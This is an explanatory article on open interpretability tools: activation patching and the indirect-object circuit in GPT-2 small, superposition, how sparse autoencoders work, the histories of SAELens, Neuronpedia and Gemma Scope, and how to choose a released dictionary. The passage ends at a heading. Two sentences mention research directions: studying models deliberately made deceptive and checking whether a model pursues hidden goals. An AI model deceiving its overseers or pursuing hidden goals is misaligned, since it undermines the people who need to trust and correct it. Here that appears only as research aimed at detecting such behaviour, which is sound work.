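# SAELens, Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope: how open interpretability tools turned to sparse autoencoders

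## What circuits found by hand and sparse autoencoders are

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network, usually a language model, to try to explain how it produces its output. Developers train language models on text instead of writing rules for them, so nobody can look up why a model gave one answer and not another. Researchers can pick one thing a model does and work out by hand which of its parts do it. They can also start from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks the model's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which people can name. From 2024, the software library SAELens, the feature browser Neuronpedia and free releases of trained autoencoders such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope made this second method accessible to newcomers.

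### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers called a vector and changes that vector layer by layer. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place in the network for one token.

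GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and is small enough to run on a laptop, so interpretability researchers use it often. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, so it makes sense to ask what any one part of the model added.

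Attention heads carry information between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, gathers information mainly from the tokens with high weights, and adds it to the current token's residual stream. (Researchers say the head "attends" to those tokens.) Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles one token at a time. Each neuron in the MLP computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream.

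### Finding a circuit by hand

A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour. The main tool for finding one is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

*Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* introduces TransformerLens, a free library for this kind of work, and includes a worked example on indirect object identification, which here means finishing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Both prompts begin "After John and Mary went to the store". In the clean prompt, Mary then gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right answer is John. In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk, so the right answer is Mary. The example measures the logit for John minus the logit for Mary, which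 is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so GPT-2 small gets both right.

The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the residual stream at one layer and one token with the one from the clean run. If the measure rises from −2.738 towards 4.276, that vector held the information about who gave the milk; if it barely changes, the vector held nothing relevant to the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer and token takes about two hundred short runs and maps where the model holds this information. In the early layers, only the giver's name matters, because it is the only token that differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last token, where the model uses it to predict a name.

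In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the two directions of swapping test different things. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows what is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows what the behaviour needs. Suppose a behaviour needs two heads at once. Restoring either head alone achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted, so a researcher who only tried restoring single heads would miss both. Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour and so reveals that head's role. If either head can instead produce the behaviour without the other, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing.

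The choice of prompts also limits which parts of the model researchers can find. Comparing two prompts that differ only in who does the giving can locate the parts that track the giver, but not parts that do the same work on both prompts, such as whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise using narrow differences to explore and a much wider range of prompts to confirm a suspected circuit.

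The best-known result of this method comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found a circuit for the same task in the same model. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a finer version of patching, in which a swap affects only the connection between two chosen parts. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the logit of the right name. These heads attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Movers. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name, and those four rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, drop the repeated one and output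 the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues' own tests show that even this circuit, the standard example of one found by hand, is incomplete. When they replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, though it contains only about 1% of the possible combinations of head and token position. But when they disabled all the Name Movers in the intact model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found some where the difference was large. They did not study the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed.

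TransformerLens made such experiments easy to run. Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, because he was frustrated with the open-source tools then available and wanted people outside industry labs to be able to enter the field. One command runs a model and stores all its activations. Another runs it again with a hook, a small function written by the user that changes an activation during the run. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, counts 48 supported architectures and 9,000 models. Researchers still had to come up with a hypothesis about what each group of heads in the circuit does, and a way to test it.

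### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

Researchers largely gave up on explaining MLPs one neuron at a time, because many of the neurons they examined responded to several unrelated things. In a small model studied at Anthropic, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023).

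The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to compress five made-up concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

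If two directions are not quite at right angles, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It is a small problem when concepts are rare, because two of them seldom appear together. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so large models have far more room for concepts than a two-dimensional space does. Under this arrangement, a single neuron responds to a mix of concepts because it is one axis of the space and many concept directions lie partly along it.

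How far this carries over from toy networks to real ones was unclear to Elhage and colleagues themselves. Nor does superposition account for every muddled neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed concepts. They concluded that designing cleaner models would not work and turned to untangling the activations of ordinary ones. (Whether neurons are really so hard to read is again in dispute, now that Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, have found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.)

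### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active units out of many. For an activation x, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its two halves like this:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, f(x), is a long list of numbers, one for each feature, called the feature activations. The bottom line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, then adds up the results and a constant to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error.

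The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the number of features is its width. A dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, because under superposition there should be more concepts than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues split the activations of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small over a great many activations, 8 billion of them in Bricken and colleagues' case:

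loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, the penalty discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful, and nobody gives the SAE a list of concepts to look for. A person or a language model names the features later, after inspecting the passages where they are active. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues call the learned units "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. Most other writers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that a latent may match no concept in the model.

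SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, with an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, adopted TopK, which keeps only the K largest values and needs no penalty. Gemma Scope combines JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each feature, with a penalty on the number of active features. The average of that number over tokens is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

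### A dictionary small enough to check by hand

In a small example, each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.6, 0.8). The activation to rebuild is (3, 4).

P and Q together can reconstruct (3, 4) with strengths 3 and 4. R can reconstruct it alone with strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both solutions are exact, so they differ only in their penalty. R has the lower penalty whether we count active features (1 versus 2) or use the L1 penalty (5 versus 7).

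The L1 penalty also shrinks the strength of every active feature, including R in this example. With λ = 1, using R at its true strength gives a penalty of 5 and no error. Lowering the strength to 4.5 gives a penalty of 4.5 and an error of 0.25, for a total of 4.75. Training therefore lowers the strength, and the reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6). Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for dropping the penalty.

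The encoder still has to find the sparse answer. Suppose it measures how far (3, 4) extends along each direction. It gets 3 for P, 4 for Q and 5 for R. All three are positive, so ReLU keeps them all and the decoder returns (6, 8), twice the input. A bias of −4 on every feature would set P and Q to zero, but it would also cut R from 5 to 1. TopK with K = 1 keeps R at its full 5, and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 4.5. Both functions select which features are active without changing their strength, while a bias with ReLU affects both.

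The arithmetic cannot show whether R is the right answer. The text may have contained two concepts, one along P and one along Q, that happened to occur together. The SAE would still use R, because that description is shorter. Training for sparsity assumes that the shorter description is usually the true one. This assumption is reasonable if concepts are rare, but a trained dictionary's low loss does not prove it.

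### Starting from a behaviour or from a dictionary

Researchers who begin a circuit project have a behaviour to explain. They know the model's heads and layers, but have to find out which ones matter and what to call them. Wang and colleagues knew that certain heads raised the right name's logit before they named those heads. Researchers who begin a dictionary project with a released SAE have thousands of features on the first day, often already labelled, and have to look for a use for them. In these projects, evidence that a feature affects the model's behaviour comes last, if at all.

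Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, took the second route on the task that Wang and colleagues had studied. They used SAELens to load a ready-made dictionary of 24,576 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, ran 300 prompts, and looked for features that were more active when the model failed to produce the right name. The main run and its analysis took about twenty minutes on a laptop. The strongest feature had a Neuronpedia label about cryptographic keys, and it was active almost only where the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature's contribution from the residual stream did not support the idea that it caused the failures, since accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

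## How beginners' projects moved from circuits to dictionaries

Nobody could have done Moghadasi and Ghaderi's project in twenty minutes in the summer of 2023, because neither SAELens nor a labelled dictionary for GPT-2 small's residual stream existed. Beginners could patch activations with TransformerLens or look at individual neurons. Over the next two and a half years, a small group of people, many of whom worked together, built the missing tools. They also changed which projects they recommended to beginners, though it is harder to establish to what extent beginners followed those recommendations.

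### From a labelling game to a feature browser

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia that summer as a reference work on GPT-2 small's neurons, using data and code from OpenAI. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read passages in which a neuron was active and described what it responded to. A language model scored each description, and Lin hoped to use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

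Players needed no technical knowledge, and no later release has required so little. But they were labelling data for someone else's research question, and the scoring was crude. If a neuron was active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best description would be a cat with a colour before it, yet the scorer often gave "the word 'cat'" a higher score. Players therefore beat GPT-4 by scoring higher, which didn't always mean explaining the neuron better. They could also label about 3,000 features from sparse autoencoders that Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart had trained. Lin found these less muddled than neurons, and said there were so few because GPUs and time were short.

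That shortage eased in early 2024. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind were then mentoring Joseph Bloom, a former data scientist, through MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research. Bloom trained a dictionary of about 25,000 features on the residual stream at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and published all 12 dictionaries with the training code. Bloom admitted the code was messy, but three lines of it loaded the model, a dictionary and text to run through them. The code later grew into SAELens.

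Lin soon collected example passages for the first 3,000 or so features in each layer and put them on Neuronpedia under the name "res-jb", short for residuals by Joseph Bloom. Because Bloom had released the weights, another researcher was able to load the same dictionaries and measure their reconstruction, which came out much worse than Bloom had reported. After some days of comparing code, Riggs traced the gap to passage length. Bloom had trained and tested the dictionaries on passages of 128 tokens, and they did badly on longer ones.

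Bloom then helped give Neuronpedia a new purpose. Lin had come to think that the game served only a small part of one research question, and closed it in early 2024 to build tools for researchers working with sparse autoencoders. Visitors could now type a sentence and see which of the roughly 300,000 features in Bloom's dictionaries were active on it. They could also save lists of features and share links to individual ones, and researchers could have Neuronpedia host their own dictionaries. Lin and Bloom openly acknowledged that sparse autoencoders might not work, and hoped the site would help people find out sooner if so.

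### Newer models, and circuits again

In August 2024, when GPT-2 small was five years old, Gemma Scope gave beginners dictionaries for every layer of two models from that year. Lieberum and colleagues released the dictionaries because the cost of training a full set was holding back researchers outside industry. Most earlier work on modern models had covered only one layer, but Lieberum's team covered every layer so that people could trace circuits through a whole model. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges helped build the demonstration on Neuronpedia, where beginners could try the features without installing anything.

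In March 2025 Lin published Neuronpedia's code and more than 4 terabytes of data, which covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and other directions, most of them with automatic labels. Researchers could then add new functions themselves instead of waiting for Lin's small team to build them. They could also run a private copy of the site for a dictionary they had trained.

Neuronpedia brought circuits back in June 2025 by adding a tool that graphs the dictionary features leading to one output of a model. Users no longer had to decide in advance which attention heads to patch. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which added dictionaries for ten Gemma 3 models. It included transcoders, which suit this kind of graph, for every layer.

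The same people worked on several of these projects. Callum McDougall wrote the open version of Anthropic's feature page that Bloom and Lin both used in 2024, and then led the work on Gemma Scope 2. According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), SAELens and Neuronpedia now belong to one organisation, Decode, where David Chanin develops SAELens. A few people's opinions about what is worth doing could therefore spread quickly, along with their software.

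### What mentors suggested

Senior researchers in this field publish lists of open problems for newcomers. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published around the start of 2023, had chapters on toy language models, circuits in real language models, small networks that learn algorithms, and superposition. The accompanying *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* let people sort the problems by difficulty and sign up for one.

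The list does not discuss sparse autoencoders. In July 2024 Nanda added a warning that the list was out of date, and gave as an example that it left them out even though he now considered them one of the more interesting areas. The omission is weak evidence of a change in taste, because the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular appeared only in the autumn of 2023, and the list already had a chapter on superposition, the problem they are supposed to solve.

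Bloom's release in early 2024 came with ideas for small projects, meant for people who wanted to try sparse autoencoders before committing to them. Nanda then wrote the 25 problems in the Gemma Scope paper. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) revised them into a list of 22 and said the changes reflected how their views had shifted over the previous year.

| Theme | Problems in the Gemma Scope paper | Problems in the Gemma Scope 2 paper |
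|---|---|---|
| Understanding sparse autoencoders | 5 | 4 |
| Using them on real-world tasks | 4 | 7 |
| Looking for their faults | 5 | 4 |
| Finding circuits with them | 3 | 3 |
| Answering older questions about models | 5 | 4 |
| Improving them | 3 | 0 |

Circuits are on all three lists. In 2024 Nanda asked what algorithm Gemma 2 2B uses to add numbers, a question that would have fitted easily among the 200 problems. McDougall and colleagues ask the same of Gemma 3 4B, and whether the answer resembles the one Anthropic found in its own model. The suggested tool changed between the first list and the second, and by the third, interest had moved from the tool to its uses. In the 2024 list, one question is whether sparse autoencoders find the "true" concepts in a model. The later list replaces it with a search for tasks on which they can compete with simple baselines. The new applied problems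 include explaining hallucinations and checking whether a model pursues hidden goals.

Nanda wrote two of these lists and advised on the third, so they mostly record one influential mentor's changing opinion. The two later lists also accompany a product and naturally propose things to do with it. The lists are good evidence of what beginners heard from the people they looked up to.

### What beginners did

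There is less evidence about the projects themselves. ARENA, a course that teaches technical skills for AI safety, will replace the 2024 set of dictionaries in its material with the new one, according to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Beginners on the course were therefore already learning to use released dictionaries, but the footnote does not show what they chose to work on afterwards.

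Training programmes have produced a small but steady amount of dictionary work. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries came from the MATS cohort of winter 2023–24. Andy Arditi, from the same cohort, later published dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, which Neuronpedia (2026) hosts. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still included a project from the company's fellowship programme on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. These examples happened to become visible, and they do not show what share of each cohort chose dictionaries.

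Four community projects give a small snapshot of April 2026. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, presented them together:

- Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, borrowed a method from systems biology to look for recurring patterns in graphs of dictionary features.
- Melissa Wessel built a page for comparing two features side by side.
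- Zach Goldfine, still working through the ARENA course, wrote a framework with which coding agents repeat published experiments on other models.
- Davide Zani wrote a library that runs common experiments, such as steering, with one command.

Only the first two projects depend on dictionaries, and none of the four is a circuit found by hand. But four is a very small sample, and Lin and colleagues chose these projects for a site that hosts dictionaries.

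McDougall and colleagues mention a "surge of recent work" with sparse autoencoders but give no number. Counting papers would give only limited evidence of what beginners worked on, because most published papers are not anybody's first project. The field also grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so papers on dictionaries and papers on hand-found circuits could both have multiplied. A better test would be to work out what share of all first projects in a programme such as MATS used each method each year.

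Even a clear shift in those shares would not reveal its cause. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper, and a 2024 sequel in which Anthropic researchers took features from a commercial Claude model, made many people want to try dictionaries whether or not convenient software existed. The software also owed a lot to that work. Bloom said the GPT-2 dictionaries trained quickly largely because of Anthropic's published advice, and Neuronpedia's feature pages follow Anthropic's design. The mentors who recommended the method also supervised the people who built the tools for it. The tools plausibly helped curious people finish projects that would otherwise have stalled, but the record up to 2025 is not enough to separate the tools' effect from that of the enthusiasm around them.

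The following two years come a little closer, because the tools went on improving while some of the most influential people lost enthusiasm.

### DeepMind's decision in 2025

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team announced that they were giving this research a lower priority.

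Smith and colleagues changed their plans after an experiment in which sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples. They write that this result was disheartening but would not have changed their plans on its own. Other groups had reported similar disappointments with other tasks, and the few clear successes against simpler methods came mostly from rather artificial settings. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, people should not have to search so hard for a task that shows it. The heavy investment had made most sense while researchers could hope that the method would transform the rest of interpretability. As that hope faded, Smith and colleagues guessed that the field was "somewhat over invested".

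This is an argument from absence, so its strength depends on how hard people had looked and whether they had looked in the right places. Smith and colleagues conceded that nobody yet knew which tasks suit sparse autoencoders best, and that fixable faults are very hard to tell from fundamental ones. They still recommended the method for finding the cause of puzzling behaviour in a model, and had found it useful themselves for spotting accidental patterns in their data. They also wanted people to take a known fault, work out why it occurs, and check that a proposed fix removes it. They thought it worthwhile to make training cheaper too, even if that lowered quality somewhat.

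The team wanted less work that only improves the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. This advice is awkward for beginners because such projects are among the easiest to set up. A beginner can train the dictionary with a library and use two standard metrics to check whether it improved. The team turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and studying models that reason at length before they answer.

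Nanda, who had done as much as anyone to bring newcomers to the field, co-wrote the post. He has since said that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead.

Nine months after the announcement, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a larger set of dictionaries than the first. In the release, Google DeepMind mentions the lower priority and hopes that the dictionaries will still be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited" about research into new architectures, but want to see large-scale circuit analysis and practical work such as debugging strange behaviour. A team can consistently supply a tool it has stopped studying, but beginners were in an odd position, with more free dictionaries than ever from people who doubted that the field should be spending so much effort on them.

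### Tools beyond dictionaries

During 2026 Lin and Chanin added three tools to Neuronpedia that need no dictionary. All three came out of research at Anthropic.

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A description scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, but Lin and Chanin warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the descriptions can still contain errors.

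The Jacobian lens estimates how a change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, and uses this to translate a middle-layer activation into words. In an example from Neuronpedia, a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Applying the lens to its activations gives "spiders", although the question never mentions them.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced HeadVis, a browser for attention heads. For each head, it shows the passages where the head is most active and the tokens the head attends to.

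With HeadVis, beginners can return to studying attention heads, the parts that made up Wang and colleagues' circuit. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) used it on a Qwen model with 192 heads to find an induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They sorted the heads by a score for that behaviour, then watched the induction head attend to earlier copies of a species name. The site has pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Sorting works only for behaviours that already have a score, so researchers still need a hypothesis to work out what an unfamiliar head does.

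The suggestions to newcomers changed again. In May 2026 Lin and Chanin listed four projects for people without much experience: training new natural language autoencoders, developing reliable tests for them, finding better ways to train them, and explaining why they can sometimes label the features of a sparse autoencoder. Only the last involves dictionaries. By June at least one volunteer, Caleb DeLeeuw, had responded to the interest in the new methods by training several natural language autoencoders for a small Gemma model on a consumer graphics card. In July, Neuronpedia asked for Jacobian lenses for models beyond the 36 it already covered.

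Work on dictionaries continued at the same time, as the main additions of those months show.

| 2026 | With dictionaries | Without dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| January | Gemma Scope 2 pages; circuit tracing for Gemma 3 | Assistant Axis, for tracking a chat model's drift from its usual character |
| April | Circuit graphs that include attention; a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features | A viewer for an OpenAI model whose weights are mostly zero |
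| May | 8 sparse autoencoders for Qwen and Olmo models | Natural language autoencoders |
| June | 6 more, for Gemma 4, Qwen and Olmo models | HeadVis |
| July | Several new contributors to SAELens | Jacobian lens |

The two columns also overlap. Users who have a dictionary can use the code for Anthropic's *headvis* to break down the link between two tokens into pairs of dictionary features. Lin and Chanin found that natural language autoencoders produced passable labels for some features, though they could not explain why.

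In autumn 2026, four of the five newest releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page did not use dictionaries, though most of the longer list below them consisted of dictionaries. By October, the latest news in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) was an improved Jacobian lens. Still, people kept releasing dictionaries, and volunteers joined SAELens after DeepMind's team had become less enthusiastic about the method. This suggests that good tools can keep an approach going without its most prominent supporters. It is weaker evidence about beginners, since people who train dictionaries or improve a library are often well past their first project.

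Some researchers have also begun to question whether circuits need dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They used this finding to build a method that automatically traces circuits through the neurons, without a trained dictionary.

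## Choosing a released dictionary

Newcomers can choose among thousands of free dictionaries, and a dictionary's name usually shows what it contains. For example, Gemma Scope 2 includes the dictionary `layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium` in the set `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`. Together the two names give the model (Gemma 3 4B), the version ("it" stands for instruction-tuned, the chat version), the site within the layer (the residual stream after the layer has added its output), the layer, the width and the L0. Swapping dictionaries takes minutes, but a project's results can depend on any of these six choices.

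### The model

A dictionary can show how a model does something only if the model can do it. Google DeepMind expects the newer Gemma 3 models to allow the study of more complex behaviour than Gemma 2 did. The larger Gemma 3 models can do more than the smaller ones but need more memory. McDougall and colleagues recommend that newcomers start with the original Gemma Scope demonstration on Neuronpedia, because it has more material for beginners.

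The two Gemma suites cover these models:

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Versions | Base, plus chat for three layers of 9B | Base and chat for every size |
| Widths on every layer | 16k and 65k on 2B; 16k and 131k on 9B | 16k and 262k |
| Widths on selected layers | Up to 1 million on 2B and 9B; 131k on 27B | Up to 1 million |
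| Transcoders | Every layer of 2B | Every layer of every model |
| Dictionaries that span layers | None | Four-layer ones for every model; whole-model ones for 270M and 1B |

Lieberum and colleagues trained the first suite at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 9B has 42, so with two widths at each site the complete sets contain 408 dictionaries, nearly all of the "more than 400" in the main release. The total is over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted. The main release has more than 30 million features, though many of them probably overlap. On the 27B model, the suite covers only the residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34.

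Gemma Scope 2 has the same three sites, plus transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. It also has dictionaries that span layers, because when a model spreads a concept over several layers, separate dictionaries might each find only a fragment. One kind, the crosscoder, covers four layers of the residual stream. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps rebuild that layer and later ones, so it cannot use information from a later layer to explain an earlier one. The other kind, the cross-layer transcoder, does a similar job for all of the model's MLPs. McDougall and colleagues trained it only for the two smallest model sizes. The number of parameters in a dictionary that spans layers grows with the square of the number of layers.

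Researchers who need a different model have plenty of alternatives, though many cover fewer layers. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in May 2026. It includes 14 sets of dictionaries for seven models, according to The Daily Pac's *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026). For the 27B model, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists dictionaries of 81,920 features on the residual stream of all 64 layers, with an L0 of either 50 or 100.

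David Chanin has covered many models at a few layers each. His *Gemma 4 SAEs* covers one layer of Gemma 4 31B. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* covers three layers of Olmo 3 7B, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* and *Gemma-4-E2B* show one layer each. Volunteers have filled some of the gaps. *gemma-loupe* covers every layer of Gemma 4 E2B, and Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers every layer of the 31B model, but with labels for only 50 of the 43,008 features in each layer.

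| Dictionaries | Models | Who trained them | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | Not in Neuronpedia's list |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Qwen team, Alibaba | All 64 of Qwen3.5-27B |
| gpt-oss | gpt-oss-20B | Andy Arditi | Not in Neuronpedia's list |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 7B | David Chanin | 4, 16 and 28 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Qwen3.5-0.8B and others | David Chanin | 11 of the 0.8B model |
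| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B and 31B | David Chanin | 17 of E2B; 7, 21 and 35 of E4B; 30 of 31B |
| gemma-loupe | Gemma 4 E2B | A volunteer | All 35 |
| Kruger's set | Gemma 4 31B | Adam Kruger | All 60 |

The language of the text matters too. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different kinds of text, it did best on mathematics exercises and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. A project on Finnish could therefore fail because of the dictionary even if the model handles Finnish well.

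### Base or chat version

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to produce a chat model that answers users. The safe choice is a dictionary made for the version under study, but for a long time most releases covered only base models. A base model's dictionary may also work on the chat model, depending on how much the further training changed the activations.

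Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base Gemma 2 9B model mostly work on the chat model too. They had the chat model write 1,024 answers, replaced its activations with reconstructions, and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token. Base dictionaries worsened its predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model did, though they compared less well on reconstruction error. They suggest that chat training mainly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a base dictionary could lack the features needed to study something specific to chat, such as refusals, even though it has little effect on prediction on average.

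The result did not carry over to Gemma 4 E4B. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, atawfeek measured how much of the variance in the chat model's activations the base dictionaries explain. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The base dictionaries scored about −1,008, −268 and −69 at the three layers, far worse than guessing the average. Leaving out the worst tokens barely changed the scores, so a few odd tokens did not cause the failure. Further training on about 25 million tokens per layer raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87, whereas the base dictionaries were trained on a billion tokens. This is one volunteer's test with a single training run per layer, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a failure. A beginner should check a borrowed base dictionary on the chat model before interpreting any of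 its features.

Gemma Scope 2 mostly removes this problem by supplying both versions. McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary and trained it further on conversations. Starting from the base dictionary makes training faster. It also lets researchers compare the two directly, because each chat feature began as a particular base feature. The conversations combine users' prompts from two public collections with answers written by the matching Gemma model. For the few chat dictionaries in the first suite, Lieberum and colleagues had used ordinary documents with chat markers around them.

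### Layer and site

The right layer is one where the model already holds the information the project is about. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 act on the last token so that the model picks the right name. A dictionary for layer 3 would not show this at that token, and a beginner could wrongly conclude that the model has no such feature. Activation patching can narrow down the layers beforehand. Without such evidence, the middle of the model is a reasonable first guess, and releases often offer the most choice there.

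Gemma Scope 2 has its widest range of dictionaries at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. For Gemma 3 4B, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The numbers are easy to get wrong. The example code on McDougall and colleagues' page for the 4B dictionaries specifies layer 12, which is one of the four layers for the 270M model, not the 4B model. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 12 is the thirteenth.

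The choice of site depends on whether researchers want to find what information the model holds at some point or which part of it computed that information. Google DeepMind recommends the residual stream for finding features connected to a behaviour and for steering (changing the model's output by adding to its activations). But a feature found there may come from any earlier layer. A dictionary for the MLP output or the attention output covers only what one layer adds. The attention dictionaries work on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end, so researchers can also see how much of a feature's direction lies in each head's part. Google DeepMind recommends the transcoders for studying circuits.

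Reconstruction scores are a poor guide to the best site. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) more than replacing an MLP or attention output does, even though the dictionaries miss a similar share of the variance at all three sites. Any one MLP contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error for later layers, while an error in the residual stream affects everything after it. A smaller rise in loss therefore does not make an MLP dictionary better than a residual-stream one. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* reports that the loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05 with that residual-stream dictionary in place, and to 12.44 if the activation is removed.

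### Width and memory

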